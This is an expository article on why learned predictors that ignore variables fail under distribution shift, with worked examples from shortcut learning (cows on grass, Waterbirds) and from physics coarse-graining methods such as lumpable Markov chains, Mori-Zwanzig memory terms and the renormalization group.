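# Ignored variables as a source of failure in learned predictors

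## What it means for a predictor to ignore a variable

A predictor is a trained model that maps an input to a forecast or a label. For example, a network might take a photograph and output "cow, 95%", or a model might take a household's income and size and output the chance that the household receives food stamps. The target is what the model predicts, which in these examples is the species or whether the household receives the benefit. Features are properties of the input that a model could use, such as the animal's outline or the colour of the ground behind it. A neural network first turns the input into a list of internal numbers, called its representation, and then computes the output from those numbers.

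A world model is a predictor that forecasts how its surroundings will develop, often under a proposed action, so that a robot can compare plans before it moves. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines such a model by whether it predicts the aspects of an environment that matter for a task, and explicitly not by whether it reconstructs the complete external world.

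A world model leaves out most of the world by definition, and other predictors do so in practice. A predictor ignores a variable if its output stays the same when that variable changes and everything the predictor does use stays fixed. Nearly all of this is harmless. A cow detector, for example, doesn't need the photographer's shoe size. Ignoring a variable can cause errors when the variable bears on the target, and these errors tend to appear under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. The mix of inputs may change (more photographs taken at night), or the mix of labels (more camels), or the relation between input and label. Food stamps are an example of a change in the relation. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that eligibility rules differ between American states, so a model trained in one state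 can encounter similar households with different outcomes in another.

### Three places where a variable can drop out

An *unobserved* variable is missing from the input because nobody recorded it, privacy rules kept it out, or the measurement was too crude. Reddy and colleagues hold that distribution shifts usually come from a change in such a variable. In their small demonstration, an outcome Y depends on an observed X and a hidden U whose average differs between environments. Y rises with X within every environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data learned that Y falls as X rises (an instance of Simpson's paradox). Methods designed for robustness to distribution shift behaved similarly. Collecting more pairs of X and Y from the same environments would not have corrected the slope. Summary statistics of each environment were enough to recover the correct direction, and an extra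 variable that carried information about U improved the predictions further.

A variable is *unencoded* if it was in the input but is not in the representation. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) starts from the data processing inequality, which says that a function of the input cannot contain more information about the target than the input does. The same limit applies to layers computed from the representation, so if the representation of a photograph has lost the animal's shape, no later layer can recover it. Recovering the shape requires retraining the part of the network that dropped it.

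An *unused* variable is in the representation, but the output does not depend on it, or depends on it too weakly to matter. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied this with Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training images. Their network reached 73.8% worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background it handled worst. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. A network trained only on matching images reached 38.4% with backgrounds and 94% without. These networks could therefore recognise the birds, but the background overrode that information when both were present. "Unused" is slightly too strong, since the bird still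 contributed: each network's output was roughly the sum of its output for the bird and its output for the background. The networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which may have supplied the bird features, although Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other datasets without that head start.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often the correct answer is present inside a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, when its output is wrong. They asked two such models for the colour, material or shape of an object across some 6,000 images, and checked for the correct answer with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given variable from a model's representation. The correct answer was present in an estimated 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.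 The lower bounds, which rest on an assumption about how the probe errs, are 77.5% and 61.0%. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

A predictor's output alone does not show whether the predictor failed to encode a variable or encoded it without using it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on composite images with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder picture below, where the two halves agreed perfectly in training. Worst-group accuracy fell to 0% for every type of lower picture. A simple classifier fitted to the networks' representation could still identify the lower picture with good accuracy when it was a digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. Refitting the last layer is therefore enough to repair the networks trained with digits or clothing, but probably not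 those trained with vehicles.

### Why ignoring is necessary and often helps

A predictor has finite computing power, so it cannot represent everything in the world. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's changes of state under limited computing resources. Most of a video frame's content is viewpoint, lighting, texture, sensor noise and clutter, and a compression that kept all of it would have little room for whatever governs how objects move.

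That makes ignoring variables unavoidable, but it can also improve predictions, as Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) show in *StarWM*. In their test scene, a geometric object appears over random video backgrounds. An agent's actions determine the object's shape, colour and size, but its position is random at every step and therefore useless for prediction. DreamerV3, an established world model, learns by reconstructing every pixel, so large areas of background influence its training more than a small moving object does. Its representation recorded the random position almost exactly but lost information about the object's shape over 15 steps of imagined future. StarWM reconstructs only the regions that a separate attention module selects. It discarded most of the position information and kept shape, colour and size almost perfectly. When Zhang and colleagues made the position predictable,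 StarWM retained that too, so it does not simply drop spatial information.

There is a general result behind this. Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as a variable N that affects the input but carries no information about the target, and they call a representation sufficient if it keeps everything the input contains about the target. For a sufficient representation R of an input X with target Y, they prove that

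I(R;N) ≤ I(R;X) − I(X;Y),

where I(A;B), the mutual information, is the number of bits that A tells about B. The right-hand side is a surplus: all that the representation retains about the input, less the part that concerns the target. If a representation keeps 20 bits about a photograph and only 1 of them concerns the label, up to 19 bits can be nuisance. Reducing the total while keeping that 1 bit squeezes the nuisances out, and what has gone can no longer tempt the final classifier into fitting accidental correlations in the training set.

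### The cost of leaving a variable out

Suppose a predictor keeps a variable Z and ignores a variable U. The harm from ignoring U is the extra loss it causes, so measuring it requires a way to score predictions. The usual choice is log loss, which is the logarithm of the inverse of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. In base 2, a probability of 95% gives a loss of 0.074 bits, 50% gives 1 bit, and 5% gives 4.322 bits.

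An ideal predictor outputs the true probabilities given what it has. With Z alone, its average loss is H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. With Z and U together, the average loss is H(Y|Z,U). The difference is the price of ignoring U:

I(Y;U|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|Z,U).

This quantity is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits of information U provides about Y when Z is already known. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves the equality for a predictor that gains one feature at a time. *MinShap* (2026) gives a related result for log loss and any other score on which only the true probabilities do best. Under such a score, dropping variables leaves an ideal predictor's performance unchanged if and only if the target is independent of them given the variables the predictor keeps.

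How much information a predictor loses by ignoring a variable depends on the variables Z it keeps. Dropping a highly informative variable loses nothing if Z already contains the same information. Dropping a variable that is uninformative on its own can lose a lot. In the exclusive-or task, for example, the label records whether two yes/no features differ. If the features are independent fair coin flips, neither one alone helps predict the label, but the two together determine it. A predictor that keeps one and drops the other therefore loses a full bit of information about the label.

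Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, asked which ways of scoring give a consistent value to extra information. They required only that redescribing the target, without losing anything relevant, must never raise that value. If the target has three or more possible values, the only measure that meets this requirement is conditional mutual information, which can be expressed in bits, up to a constant factor. If the target has two possible values, other measures also meet it, so using bits is only a reasonable convention.

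The formula is limited in two ways. It describes an ideal predictor, which never does worse when given an extra variable, but a real network can do worse, as DreamerV3 did with the random positions. Each term is also an average over some set of conditions, in practice the training conditions.

### Shape and background, worked through

In a hypothetical training set, half the photographs show cows and half show camels. The animal's shape always gives the correct label. The background agrees with the label in 95% of the photographs of each animal, with cows on grass and camels on sand. Without information about a photograph, the uncertainty about its label is 1 bit.

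A predictor that keeps the shape has no uncertainty left, so ignoring the background costs it nothing.

Now let the predictor keep the background and ignore the shape. Faced with grass, the ideal output is "cow, 95%"; faced with sand, "camel, 95%". It is right 95% of the time, and its average loss is

0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.286 bits.

A predictor that used both the background and the shape would have zero loss, so the conditional mutual information between label and shape, given the background, is 0.286 bits per photograph. Ignoring the shape increases the loss by this amount, which is small enough that a developer might not notice it. If the background agreed with the label in every training photograph, ignoring the shape would not increase the loss at all, and no test on photographs from the same source could distinguish a predictor that used the shape from one that used the background.

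Then the photographs start coming from zoos and farms where grass and sand are equally likely behind either animal. The predictor still gives one animal a 95% probability every time, because nothing in its input indicates the change, but it is now right only half the time. Its average loss is 0.5 × 0.074 + 0.5 × 4.322 = 2.20 bits. Answering "50–50" for every photograph would give a loss of 1 bit, so the predictor loses an extra 1.20 bits by being more confident than the new conditions justify.

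The same arithmetic gives the loss for any level of agreement:

| Background agrees with label, in use | Accuracy | Confidence in the output | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 95% | 0.286 bits |
| 78% | 78% | 95% | 1.01 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 2.20 bits |
| 5% (reversed) | 5% | 95% | 4.11 bits |

When the background always matches the label in training, ignoring the animal's shape adds nothing to the training loss but can do the most harm later. The ideal predictor that ignores shape would then output 100%, so a single cow on sand would give it infinite log loss. Real networks stop short of 100%, so their losses stay finite, but they follow the same pattern. In the Waterbirds experiment, worst-group accuracy was far lower after training on images that always matched.

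### A bet on future conditions

In training, the shape adds 0.286 bits about the label for a predictor that already has the background. When the background is random with respect to the label, the shape adds a full bit. Only the distribution has changed, not the animals or the predictor. The distribution also determines whether the background is a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense. In training it is not, because it carries 0.714 bits about the label, but among the zoo photographs it carries none and so is a nuisance.

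Ignoring a variable is therefore safe only while the conditions that made it unnecessary last. The background-only predictor does worse than a 50–50 answer when agreement falls below about 78%. The predictor that relies on shape also depends on conditions, and would fail on photographs taken in fog or from too far away. Physicists constantly ignore variables when they use coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with a shorter one, and they often have good reason to expect it to work.

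Using a variable can make a predictor less accurate when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained a model to forecast how often one search algorithm beats another on a given mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the scores unevenly without changing their order does not affect which algorithm wins. A model with 59 features of the problem reached an R² (the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for) of 0.85 on the original test problems but only 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot alter reached 0.45 on both. The 59-feature model is far better on the original problems, which are the ordinary test, but whether it is the better model to deploy depends on the problems it will be used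 on.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the name "shortcut" to a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails under other conditions. The pattern was already known under other names, and the paper lists several, including dataset bias, learning under covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. Its contribution was to argue that many embarrassing failures of neural networks, previously treated as separate anecdotes, were instances of this pattern. In one example, a network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, so the network could score well while learning little about the disease, but it did badly on scans from new hospitals.

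Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to distinguish images of stars from images of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fitted these data: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the objects. Nothing in the training images marked shape as the intended rule. They noted that an object recogniser should ignore where in the frame an object is, so they did not object to ignoring variables as such. Three of them went further in *Shortcuts*, a companion essay in The Gradient, and wrote that failures of this kind are the norm because models always decide on reduced information.

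The vocabulary has since mostly settled. A core feature, like the animal's shape, has a link to the target that holds in all the conditions of interest. A shortcut feature, like the background, predicts the target in training but not in all those conditions. Many papers write "spurious" for "shortcut", and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the two words as largely synonymous. Tanaka and colleagues define "spurious" more narrowly, requiring the feature to provide information about the target in training that the core feature does not. The cow's background would not count as spurious under this definition, because the shape already determines the label. The broader definition is more useful for judging trained networks. An ideal predictor that has the shape gains nothing from the background, but a real network may learn the background first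 and then never learn the shape properly, a failure known as feature suppression.

Shortcuts also occur outside image classifiers. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a language-model agent that learned by trial and reward when to search the web and when to run Python code. In training, the factual questions, which usually needed a search, came with a particular pair of formatting tags, and the mathematics questions did not. The agent learned which tool suited each task, but it also learned to associate the tags with searching. When the experimenters added the tags to a mathematics question, the agent used the search tool even though the problem needed code.

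## When a variable can safely be left out: coarse-graining in physics

A cup of tea holds nearly 10²⁵ molecules, but physicists can forecast how it cools from its temperature and the room's, without knowing the position or speed of any molecule. They trust the forecast because they can state what conditions the omitted details must meet for the simpler description to keep working, and in simple systems they can check those conditions exactly.

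### Merging states

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. The simplest way to coarse-grain one is to group its states into blocks and record only the block. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) points out that this typically destroys the Markov property. The probabilities for the next step then depend on earlier blocks as well as the present one.

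Mathematicians call a Markov chain lumpable if it keeps the Markov property after its states are merged into blocks. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) restates a theorem of Kemeny and Snell that gives the exact condition. A chain is lumpable if and only if, for every pair of blocks, all states in one block have the same total probability of moving into the other.

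Suppose a block contains two states, a and b. At each step the system leaves the block with probability 0.1 from a and 0.5 from b, and otherwise stays where it is. A model fitted to data in which a and b are equally common will learn a leaving probability of 0.3, which is the right average for those data. But the true probability is 0.46 in a population that is 90% b, and 0.14 in one that is 90% a.

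The mix also changes without any new population, because systems in b leave sooner and a growing share of those that remain are in a. If the shares start equal, the true probability of leaving is 0.30 at the first step, 0.24 at the second, 0.19 at the third and 0.16 at the fourth. After ten steps, 17.5% of the systems are still in the block, but the model predicts 2.8%.

The price of ignoring the difference between a and b is a conditional mutual information, as it was for the cow photographs. With equal shares it comes to 0.147 bits per step. Atay and colleagues show that a price of this kind always splits into two parts:

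I(next block; present state | present block) = I(next block; earlier blocks | present block) + I(next block; present state | all blocks so far).

The history of blocks can recover the "earlier blocks" part, which is why a system's time in the block helps to predict when it will leave. No record of blocks, however long, can recover the rest. Neither part can be negative, so if their sum is zero, the history adds nothing. The history can also add nothing when the sum is positive. Suppose the example is changed so that a system which enters the block, or stays in it, lands on a or b with equal chance. The leaving probability is then 0.3 whatever the history, and the blocks form a Markov chain, but knowing whether the system is in a or b would still improve the prediction by 0.147 bits.

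This altered chain is only weakly lumpable. *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* distinguishes strong lumpability, where the merged chain is Markov from every starting mix, from weak lumpability, where it is Markov from at least one. Here, the 0.3 model is exact if systems start in equal shares, but wrong on the first step if they all start in b. When a chain is only weakly lumpable, a shift in the mix of hidden states may therefore make the merged model wrong, which cannot happen under strong lumpability.

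Whether a merger is safe also depends on what the merged description is for. Atay and colleagues stress that the same chain can be lumpable for one set of blocks and not for another. They study models in which people copy one another's opinions. If every pair of people is equally likely to meet, people are interchangeable, and the number who hold each opinion is enough to predict how those numbers will change. If people meet mostly their neighbours, the numbers generally aren't enough, because a cluster of 50 dissenters changes differently from 50 scattered ones. Symmetries such as interchangeability can establish lumpability without a check of every state.

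Exact lumpability is rare, so it matters how fast the error grows when the condition nearly holds. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, prove that the error after k steps is at most

initial error + k × (largest one-step mismatch).

They measure error by adding up the differences in probability over all the detailed states, so it can never exceed 2. The initial error comes from assuming the wrong mix inside the blocks at the start. The mismatch compares two ways of predicting the detailed states one step ahead. One takes the step in the merged chain and then divides each block's probability among its states in the assumed mix. The other divides first and then takes the step in the full chain. In the original example, with equal shares at the start, the initial error is zero and the mismatch is 0.2, so the bound reaches 2 after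 ten steps and is useless from then on. The true error at that point is about 0.32 if systems that leave never return. In the altered example the mismatch is zero, so any error comes from the starting mix. Calculating the mismatch requires the transition probabilities of the full chain, which someone who has recorded only the blocks does not have.

### Eliminating a hidden variable

The same split between present, history and hidden starting point appears in systems that change continuously. Take a visible quantity x and a hidden quantity y that influence each other:

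x′ = ax + by
y′ = cx + dy

Here x′ and y′ are rates of change, and a, b, c and d are constants. Pradhan and Duraisamy (2019) use these two equations in *Variational Multiscale Closures for Finite Element Discretizations Using the Mori-Zwanzig Approach* to introduce the Mori–Zwanzig formalism, a method for rewriting a system's equations in terms of only some of its variables.

The aim is an equation for x alone. Treat x as a known input and solve the equation for y. Multiplying it by e^(−dt) and integrating from 0 to t gives

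y(t) = e^(dt) y(0) + c ∫₀ᵗ e^(ds) x(t−s) ds.

So y is made up of whatever remains of its own starting value, plus an accumulated response to everything x has done. Putting this into the equation for x gives

x′(t) = ax(t) + bc ∫₀ᵗ e^(ds) x(t−s) ds + b e^(dt) y(0).

Eliminating y in this way requires no approximation. It replaces y with a memory term, which depends on the past of x, and a term that depends on y's starting value and looks like noise to anyone who cannot see y. The formalism extends to nonlinear systems, where the same kinds of term appear. *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory* concludes that averaging the equations over the hidden variables is generally wrong unless one also adds a memory term and a noise term.

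When can y be dropped after all? Suppose that d is negative and large, say d = −k, so that y quickly forgets. The factor e^(−ks) is then close to zero except when s is smaller than a few multiples of 1/k. Over so short a time x hardly changes, so x(t−s) can come out of the integral as x(t), and what remains of the integral is about 1/k. The term in y(0) dies out at the same speed. This leaves

x′ ≈ (a + bc/k) x.

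A fast-decaying hidden variable therefore needs no memory, but the coefficient of x must be corrected for it. With a = −1, b = 1, c = 5 and k = 50, the corrected coefficient is −0.9, close to the exact long-run rate of −0.898. Setting y to zero would give −1. Pradhan and Duraisamy use a similar approximation for turbulent flow, but they replace 1/k with an adjustable memory length that they estimate while the simulation runs.

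A predictor trained only on records of x would find the coefficient −0.9 without any knowledge of y, but its forecasts can fail if the dynamics of y change. Suppose k falls from 50 to 5 while a and b, the visible part of the system, stay the same. Then x no longer decays to zero. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, it settles at 0.83, while the fitted model forecasts 0.011 by time 5.

The influence of some hidden variables never decays. In *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, Wang, Benner and Heiland (2026) consider a weight on a spring whose position is visible and whose velocity is not. Here d = 0, so the memory term depends on the distant past as much as on the last instant, and the starting velocity affects the motion for ever. A weight passing through the midpoint may be going up or down, and its present position doesn't show which. Wang and colleagues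 also derive the exact terms for larger linear systems. With two of five linked oscillators hidden, their equation reproduced the motion of the other three, apart from the error from the numerical time steps. They point out that such an exact equation is not yet a model of the visible variables alone, because the memory term contains the hidden dynamics and the noise term contains the hidden starting values.

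Many networks trained to forecast fluids and similar systems take only the current state as input, and earlier comparisons had found that adding past states did not help. In *On the Benefits of Memory for Modeling Time-Dependent PDEs*, Buitrago Ruiz, Marwah and colleagues (2024) could reproduce that finding only when the network's input was on a fine grid. On coarse grids, or with noisy measurements, a network with memory had up to six times less test error, and giving the memoryless network more parameters did not make up the difference. They also constructed a linear equation in which observed long waves and unobserved short waves continually affect each other. As that coupling grows, the difference between the solutions with and without memory grows without bound. They chose the equation because it is easy to solve, so it shows how large the error can get but does not indicate its typical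 size.

The right amount of memory also varies, and a variable that is safe to ignore at one resolution may matter at another. *How Much Memory Do We Need?* (2026) describes a network that adjusts the weight of its memory to the data. At a grid resolution of 32, its error was 55–79% lower than that of the best network with a fixed memory. At 128, it was 25–40% lower.

### Relevant and irrelevant directions

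Physicists use the renormalization group to work out which details matter at large scales. The usual example is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of spins that each point up or down, where neighbours tend to align. Physicists replace every 2 × 2 block of spins with one spin that follows the majority, then describe the smaller grid by a model of the same kind with adjusted parameters. Repeating these steps shows which parameters grow and which fade at larger scales.

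Some models stay the same under this procedure, and physicists call such a model a fixed point. A magnet at its critical temperature, where it is on the verge of losing its magnetisation, approaches one. Near a fixed point, small departures from it grow or shrink by a constant factor per round. Coarse-graining by a length factor b₁ and then by b₂ must have the same effect as coarse-graining once by b₁b₂, so the factor λ(b) has to satisfy λ(b₁)λ(b₂) = λ(b₁b₂). This forces it to be a power:

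λ(b) = b^y.

Kline and Palmer (2021) make this point in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*. A direction is relevant if its exponent y (not the hidden variable y above) is positive, because departures along it grow, and irrelevant if y is negative. If y is zero, the direction is marginal, and this rule doesn't determine whether departures grow or shrink.

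In the two-dimensional Ising model, the distance from the critical temperature is a relevant parameter with y = 1. The table shows how it changes over five rounds of coarse-graining, each of which halves the number of spins along a side. For comparison, the table includes a hypothetical irrelevant parameter with y = −2 that starts thirty times larger.

| Round | Distance from critical temperature (y = 1) | Irrelevant parameter (y = −2) |
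|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.0047 |
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.320 | 0.0003 |

By the end, the temperature difference is about a thousand times as large as the other quantity. (The power law holds only close to the fixed point, so the last entries in its column are rough.) The current size of an effect is a poor guide to whether it will matter at another scale. Very different materials also behave alike near their critical points because they differ mostly in irrelevant parameters.

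The result is much stronger than the observation that a variable didn't matter in some set of data, but it applies only to large-scale behaviour near one particular fixed point. Someone who wants to predict a single spin needs the details that coarse-graining removes.

### Dangerously irrelevant variables

Some parameters that shrink under coarse-graining cannot be set to zero, even for large-scale behaviour, because the quantity of interest has no sensible value without them. Physicists call these parameters "dangerously irrelevant".

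The textbook case is a magnet in more than four dimensions, which exists only on paper but is easy to solve. Its magnetisation m settles where the energy

f(m) = r m² + u m⁴

is lowest. Below the critical temperature r is negative, and the minimum lies at m = √(|r|/2u). Take r = −1. With u = 0.5 the magnetisation is 1, with u = 0.005 it is 10, and with u = 0.00005 it is 100. With u = 0 there is no minimum at all, and the magnetisation runs off to infinity. In five dimensions u has exponent −1, so it halves whenever the length scale doubles, and it looks like something to discard.

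Discarding it gives a wrong prediction even where the answer stays finite. In five dimensions, coarse-graining by b multiplies r by b², u by 1/b and m by b^(3/2). Coarse-grain until r has grown to −1, which takes b = |r|^(−1/2). The original magnetisation is then

m = |r|^(3/4) × (magnetisation at r = −1 and u|r|^(1/2)).

Near the critical temperature |r| is small, so the u in the bracket is nearly zero. The bracket grows as one over the square root of this u, which multiplies the |r|^(3/4) outside the bracket by |r|^(−1/4), so m vanishes as |r|^(1/2). If the bracket approached a constant instead, m would vanish as |r|^(3/4). At |r| = 0.01, |r|^(1/2) is 0.1 and |r|^(3/4) is 0.032, about a factor of three smaller.

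Only friction limits the height of a swing that someone pushes in time with its motion, so a model that drops friction because it is small predicts that the swing goes higher forever. A small variable can safely be left out only if the target changes smoothly as the variable goes to zero.

### A network that learned what to keep

In these examples a person chose the blocks. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, used a neural network to select what to keep. They gave it samples of Ising spins and no information about the energy. Each sample has a small block of spins, a buffer around the block, and the environment beyond the buffer. The network computes one or more new variables from the block, and training maximises the mutual information between these variables and the environment. The buffer excludes the spins next to the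 block, which share a lot of information with it about purely local fluctuations, so that only long-range information counts.

For a 2 × 2 block and one new variable, the network learned to weight the four spins equally, so that the new spin follows the block's average. This is the block spin that Leo Kadanoff introduced in the 1960s. Koch-Janusz and Ringel repeated the procedure for up to four rounds on grids of 128 × 128 spins. Samples from below the critical temperature moved towards order, and samples from above it moved towards disorder. The temperature separating the two groups gave the critical temperature to within 1%.

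They also estimated the exponent ν, which describes how the distance over which spins are correlated grows near the critical temperature. They found 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1. Since y = 1/ν for the temperature direction, the exact value gives the doubling per round in the table. An error in ν compounds over rounds. After five rounds, values of ν between 0.85 and 1.15 give growth of between 20-fold and 59-fold, compared with the exact 32-fold.

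The Ising model is an easy test because its coarse variables are also spins. In the dimer model, short rods lie on the edges of a grid so that every grid point touches exactly one rod. Its long-range behavior is described by a kind of electric field, which physicists had found through a chain of mathematical mappings. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network recovered the field from samples. They had also added pairs of linked spins that formed a conspicuous pattern but were independent of the rods and of other pairs, and the network gave these spins zero weight.

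This result depended on the training objective. A network of the same type, trained in the standard way to reproduce the distribution of the samples, learned entirely different variables in the dimer model. The DreamerV3 world model, described above, showed the same tendency when it used its capacity to represent moving backgrounds. Training a model to reproduce its input does not specifically reward it for keeping information that matters far away or later.

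Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information*, returned to the dimer model with a much faster way to estimate mutual information. This time the rods also attracted each other, so their behaviour changed with temperature. At low temperature the rods line up in one of four patterns, and the learned variables identified which one, a total of 2 bits. At high temperature the learned variables became the electric fields. As a check, Gökmen and colleagues measured how fast the correlations of one learned variable fade with distance, and found an exponent of 1.00037, where theory predicts 1. The variables worth keeping therefore depended on temperature, even though the rods and their rules stayed the same. The size of the buffer also matters. A companion paper, *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural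 estimation* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021), explains that it sets the length scale below which the method discards information.

*Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem about such coarse-graining for systems whose parts interact only over a limited range. If the new variables keep everything a block reveals about its distant environment, interactions in the coarse-grained system reach no further than in the original, so the shorter description is as simple as the one it replaces. Usually this condition cannot be met exactly, because the number and type of new variables are fixed in advance and may be unable to hold all the information. In a one-dimensional Ising chain, Lenggenhager and colleagues found that the description became simpler as the variables kept more of the information, but they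 have no general proof of this.

### The information bottleneck

Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method is a variant of a more general one called the information bottleneck. It takes an input X and a target Y and looks for a compressed version T of the input that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first quantity is how much T retains about the input, and the second is how much it retains about the target. β sets the weight of the second relative to the first. When β is large, the best T keeps fine detail, and when β is 1 or below, it keeps nothing. In the magnet, the input X is the block and the target Y is the distant environment.

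Kline and Palmer examined how closely this compression resembles the renormalization group. For variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, compressing twice gives the same result as one stronger compression, and the quantity β/(β − 1) plays the role of the length factor b. Two compressions with β = 2, for instance, each count as a factor of 2 and together as a factor of 4. The method does not use distance, since the choice of Y alone determines what counts as detail. Kline and Palmer see that as an advantage for fields such as biology, where function may matter more than size. Their result does not extend to the non-Gaussian systems where the renormalization group is most informative.

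Y can be chosen freely, but the answer is only as good as that target and the data. Suppose the background always matches the animal in the cow and camel photographs. Keeping either the shape or the background then takes 1 bit and provides 1 bit about the label, so the bottleneck objective scores them equally at every β.

### Discarding features before training

In the cases so far, dropping a variable at best left predictions no worse. When data is limited, it can improve them. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025) studied this in *Data coarse graining can improve model performance*. They used linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of features, and could calculate the expected error exactly. In their setting the features are independent, and some affect the target more strongly than others. They removed a share of the features before training, weakest first, strongest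 first, or at random.

Their formulas give the errors below when there are three features for every four training examples and the signal is four times as strong as the noise. The errors are in units of the noise variance, and a model that ignored every feature would have an error of 4.00. Regularisation is a penalty on large weights, set here to the best strength for each row.

| Features removed | Share of signal lost | Error, no regularisation | Error, best regularisation |
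|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.00 | 1.15 |
| Weakest 40% | 6.4% | 1.28 | 0.97 |
| Random 40% | 40% | 3.73 | 2.56 |
| Strongest 40% | 78.4% | 6.52 | 3.75 |

Removing the weakest 40% of features more than halves the error of plain regression. Those features carried information about the target, but the model had to estimate a weight for each from few examples, and mistakes in those weights raised the prediction error more than the information lowered it. Good regularisation achieves most of the same improvement without removing any features. With good regularisation, removing them still lowers the error from 1.15 to 0.97, so Nguyen and colleagues are right that the effect is not just a by-product of poor regularisation.

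The benefit depends on having few data. With unlimited examples the weights become exact, so leaving out a feature only loses signal. The benefit also depends on knowing which features are weak, and the study ranks them by their true coefficients. Nguyen and colleagues motivate the work with object recognition, where removing the background might push a model towards using shape. Their mathematics doesn't cover that case well, because it assumes independent features, which can't substitute for one another, while a model can use the background in place of the shape.

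### Guarantees that a learned predictor lacks

Kemeny and Snell's condition applies to every state in a block, however rare, but a training loss is an average. If only 1% of the systems in the block are in state b, ignoring the difference between a and b raises the loss by 0.007 bits per step, a twentieth of the increase when the two states are equally common. This is true even though a system in b is five times as likely to leave the block as one in a. Learning the distinction therefore barely reduces the training loss, and a model that ignores it will predict worse if b becomes common.

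We can justify dropping a fast-decaying variable only if we know its decay rate. A predictor trained on x alone never observes that variable, so training doesn't provide the rate. The fitted coefficient of −0.9 combines the visible dynamics with the hidden correction, and the two can't be separated using that number alone.

The renormalization group works on a magnet because the long-range features are the ones that matter for the questions physicists ask. Photographs lack this ordering by length. Blurring a photograph of a cow on grass also coarse-grains by length, but it keeps the green of the grass and loses the cow's outline. No known exponent marks the outline as relevant and the grass as irrelevant. Koch-Janusz and Ringel could also compare their network's variables with an exact solution, and no such solution is known for photographs.

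Other methods can make up for some of this. A forecaster can test whether the past of the visible variables improves predictions, which would reveal part of what is missing, although the altered two-state chain would pass this test. A forecaster can also certify a learned variable against a list of changes, but someone has to specify those changes first.

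## Deciding in advance which changes should make no difference

An agency can safely leave the state out of the food-stamp model if it trains and uses the model in only one state, but not if it also uses the model in states with different rules. Whether leaving out a variable is an error depends on the range of conditions in which the model will be used, so anyone checking for this error has to state that range first.

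### Effective variables and proxies

*Certifying Learned Variables* (Freeborn, 2026) sets out what such a statement must contain. The paper is about physics, where researchers now train models that produce new variables, and then the researchers present these variables as real properties of the material.

A learned variable V comes with a claim about how it governs some target Y. Freeborn divides the possible changes to the system into irrelevant ones, which should leave the relation between V and Y intact, and relevant ones, which may alter it. V is an effective variable if the relation survives every irrelevant change, and a proxy if at least one breaks it. In the photographs of cows and camels, the background is a proxy if the irrelevant changes include moving the animals to a zoo.

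A change can be irrelevant even if it alters the values of V and Y, as long as the relation between them holds. Whether V is an effective variable or a proxy also depends on how broad the claim about it is. In the earlier example with a hidden variable y, the equation x′ ≈ −0.9x worked while y decayed quickly. So x is an effective variable if the claim covers only fast decay, but a proxy if the claim is that the decay rate makes no difference.

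Both definitions cover every irrelevant change, including those nobody has tried. Freeborn therefore separates what a variable is from what anyone has reason to believe about it, and calls a variable certified when there is good reason to believe that its relation holds under all irrelevant changes. Another million photographs from the original source would certify neither the background nor the shape, because they would repeat conditions already tested.

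### Why the range has to come first

If developers see the results before choosing the range of changes that should make no difference, they can make every variable pass by calling each failure a "relevant" change, leaving only the cases where the model worked.

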